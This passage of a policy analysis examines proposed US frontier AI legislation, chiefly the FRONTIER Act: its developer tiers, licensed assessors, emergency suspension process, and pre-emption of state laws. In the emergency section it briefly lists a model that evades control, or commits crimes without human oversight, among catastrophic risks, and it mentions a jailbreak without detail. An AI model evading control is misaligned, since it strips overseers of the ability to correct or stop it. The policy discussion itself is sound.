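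The administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Federal Trade Commission has since proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state laws.

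No court has settled the matter. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Until a court or Congress decides, developers have to comply with state laws that the federal government is trying to remove, which is harder to plan for than either a state system or a national one.

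### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. Under the draft, large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Roll Call reports that these auditors would check twice a year whether each developer was in compliance and whether its safety framework was adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

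The developer would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. The auditors' reports would still go to CAISI, so a company that ignored a serious warning could not easily hide it from the government.

The draft would also have frozen state laws on frontier development for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state protections. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Transformer reports that the freeze left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this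 Congress. Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the whole draft and instead tried to pass parts of it as separate bills.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most important of these bills is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July and Trahan co-sponsored. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules, license auditors and receive incident reports. Nolan reports that Trahan argues AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not in the national security apparatus.

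The bill has three levels of duties for companies that train models above its compute threshold:

| Developer | Size, over the past three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish a safety framework; undergo an annual audit of compliance with it |
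| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

The lower revenue threshold covers some heavily funded companies that the June draft would have missed, but a laboratory with no sales would still avoid the audit, which applies only to companies that meet both conditions.

The licensed assessor deals with the problem of the bad safety plan. It would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any faults. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This sounds precise but is very hard to apply. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $5 billion a year, and one assessor puts the chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster in that year at 0.1%:

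0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The model passes. If another assessor puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities, so a developer could get opposite results from two honest assessors.

### How the FRONTIER Act would handle an emergency

Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance). The bill's emergency rules come closest to this. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers harm from weapons, from certain crimes the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and from a model that evades control.

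The legislation would give developers protections that Anthropic did not have in June. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before ordering a suspension. The order would have to explain the danger and state what would end the suspension. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it justified the order.

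The process could still be slow. A developer that asked for a hearing on the day it received a provisional order might wait 30 days for a decision, and the order could then last another seven:

30 + 7 = 37 days

The bill offers a more predictable process, but it might keep a model off the market for longer than the improvised process did. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. Under the bill, a provisional order could last up to 45 days. The secretary could follow it with a final order lasting 90 days, and renew that order after making a new finding. Until the final order, a developer could go to court only on constitutional grounds.

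It is also unclear how the bill would have treated Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could find the same flaws. That evidence would count in Anthropic's favour under the industry's jailbreak scales, but it might not under the bill. The bill excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general kind, so the exclusion would not cover software flaws that only GPT-5.5 and similar models could find. Anthropic's lawyers could still argue that the help was "publicly available" under another part of the definition, and a court might have to decide.

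The emergency section would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future secretary could issue a similar export order and say its purpose was to prevent diversion to an enemy. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for the order.

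### State laws under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set terms for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Lawyers could argue about whether an existing duty counts as "new".

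The bill could also remove some state duties before federal ones replaced them. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the replacements were ready. If the July version became law on 1 March 2027, the under secretary's main rules would be due on 28 August, and existing large developers would not have to publish a safety framework or complete an audit until 1 March 2028. The clause against state laws has no such delay, so for up to a year nobody could enforce California's rule that developers follow a published safety plan, although they would have to publish reports on new models from the start.

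The bill also lacks job protections for employees who report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it drops the protections in the June draft, so an employee could lose her job for reporting an incident. This weakens incident reporting, which depends heavily on people inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which is only partly right because members of the public could report critical incidents confidentially to the under secretary.

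### The bill's chances after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass by early January, when this Congress ends, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for companies that use AI systems to help build new models. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

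Her change protects state experiments but provides much less certainty than a single rulebook would. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but did not require audits, while the federal law allowed 72 hours and required audits. A court comparing the two laws as a whole might find the state law weaker. If it compared them one provision at a time, the 24-hour rule would survive. Developers would not know which deadline applied until a court or the under secretary decided.

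President Trump is a larger obstacle. He prefers "self-policing" and has opposed measures that might hold the industry back, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A developer planning a model for 2027 should probably assume that the voluntary system will still be in place.

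### Where the developers stand

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Its preferred approach, outlined in a June blueprint, was to write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint also proposed strengthening CAISI.

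OpenAI's support for binding rules is significant because the rules would apply to OpenAI itself, but the company would also gain from them. It already has to meet these requirements in California, so a national version would add little work, and pre-emption would protect it from stricter state laws later.

Other developers want different things. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block an unsafe release through a statutory process, which goes beyond publishing plans and reports. Meta rejected even the EU's voluntary code. xAI signed the code's safety chapter but went to court against Colorado's law. Companies that say they want certainty may therefore mean a published test, a single regulator or fewer rules.

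### How much certainty a law would add

The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act improve on the voluntary federal review in different places:

| Developers' demand | Voluntary federal review | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scope | Secret threshold; a developer can ask | Public compute threshold, plus models the Commission designates | Public thresholds for compute, revenue and spending |
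| Published criteria | Classified benchmark | General duties, with detail in a voluntary code | A general standard, with detail left to later rules |
| Deadline | 30 days, then a partner stage of unknown length | None for an evaluation by the Commission | None for a review before release; limits on emergency orders |
| Named decision-maker | NSA director for coverage; unclear afterwards | European Commission | Under secretary for rules; commerce secretary for emergencies |
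| Correction or appeal | No formal procedure | EU Court of Justice | Hearing, then federal court |

A statute helps most in settling what is covered, who decides and how to appeal, and less in setting criteria, because legislators cannot settle technical questions that testers still disagree about. The FRONTIER Act leaves it to an agency to write rules within 180 days on the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of assessors and what counts as a major change to a model. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and companies can challenge the rules in court. The agency would, however, have to publish a draft and consider comments on it, which the White House did not do with its framework.

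The bill also does nothing to organise testing before release, which is what developers complained about in June. The voluntary review could continue unchanged alongside it. A developer could sue if officials limited a model for catastrophic-risk reasons without using the emergency procedure. But a company that received an informal request like the one OpenAI got for GPT-5.6 might still comply rather than sue the government.

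A law can also keep a poor measure in place for years. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Developers would know that the rule could never suddenly expand to cover them, and they would get at least 180 days' notice of changes. But if better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the model would fall below the threshold and outside the whole Act, including its emergency powers. Officials would have to ask Congress for a new law or go back to improvising with export controls.

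Congress could avoid this by letting the under secretary add a model below the threshold after publishing evidence of its capabilities, much as the European Commission can. A developer near the threshold would be a little less certain whether its model was covered. It could regain most of that certainty if the law let it ask for a ruling during training and required an answer within, say, 30 days.
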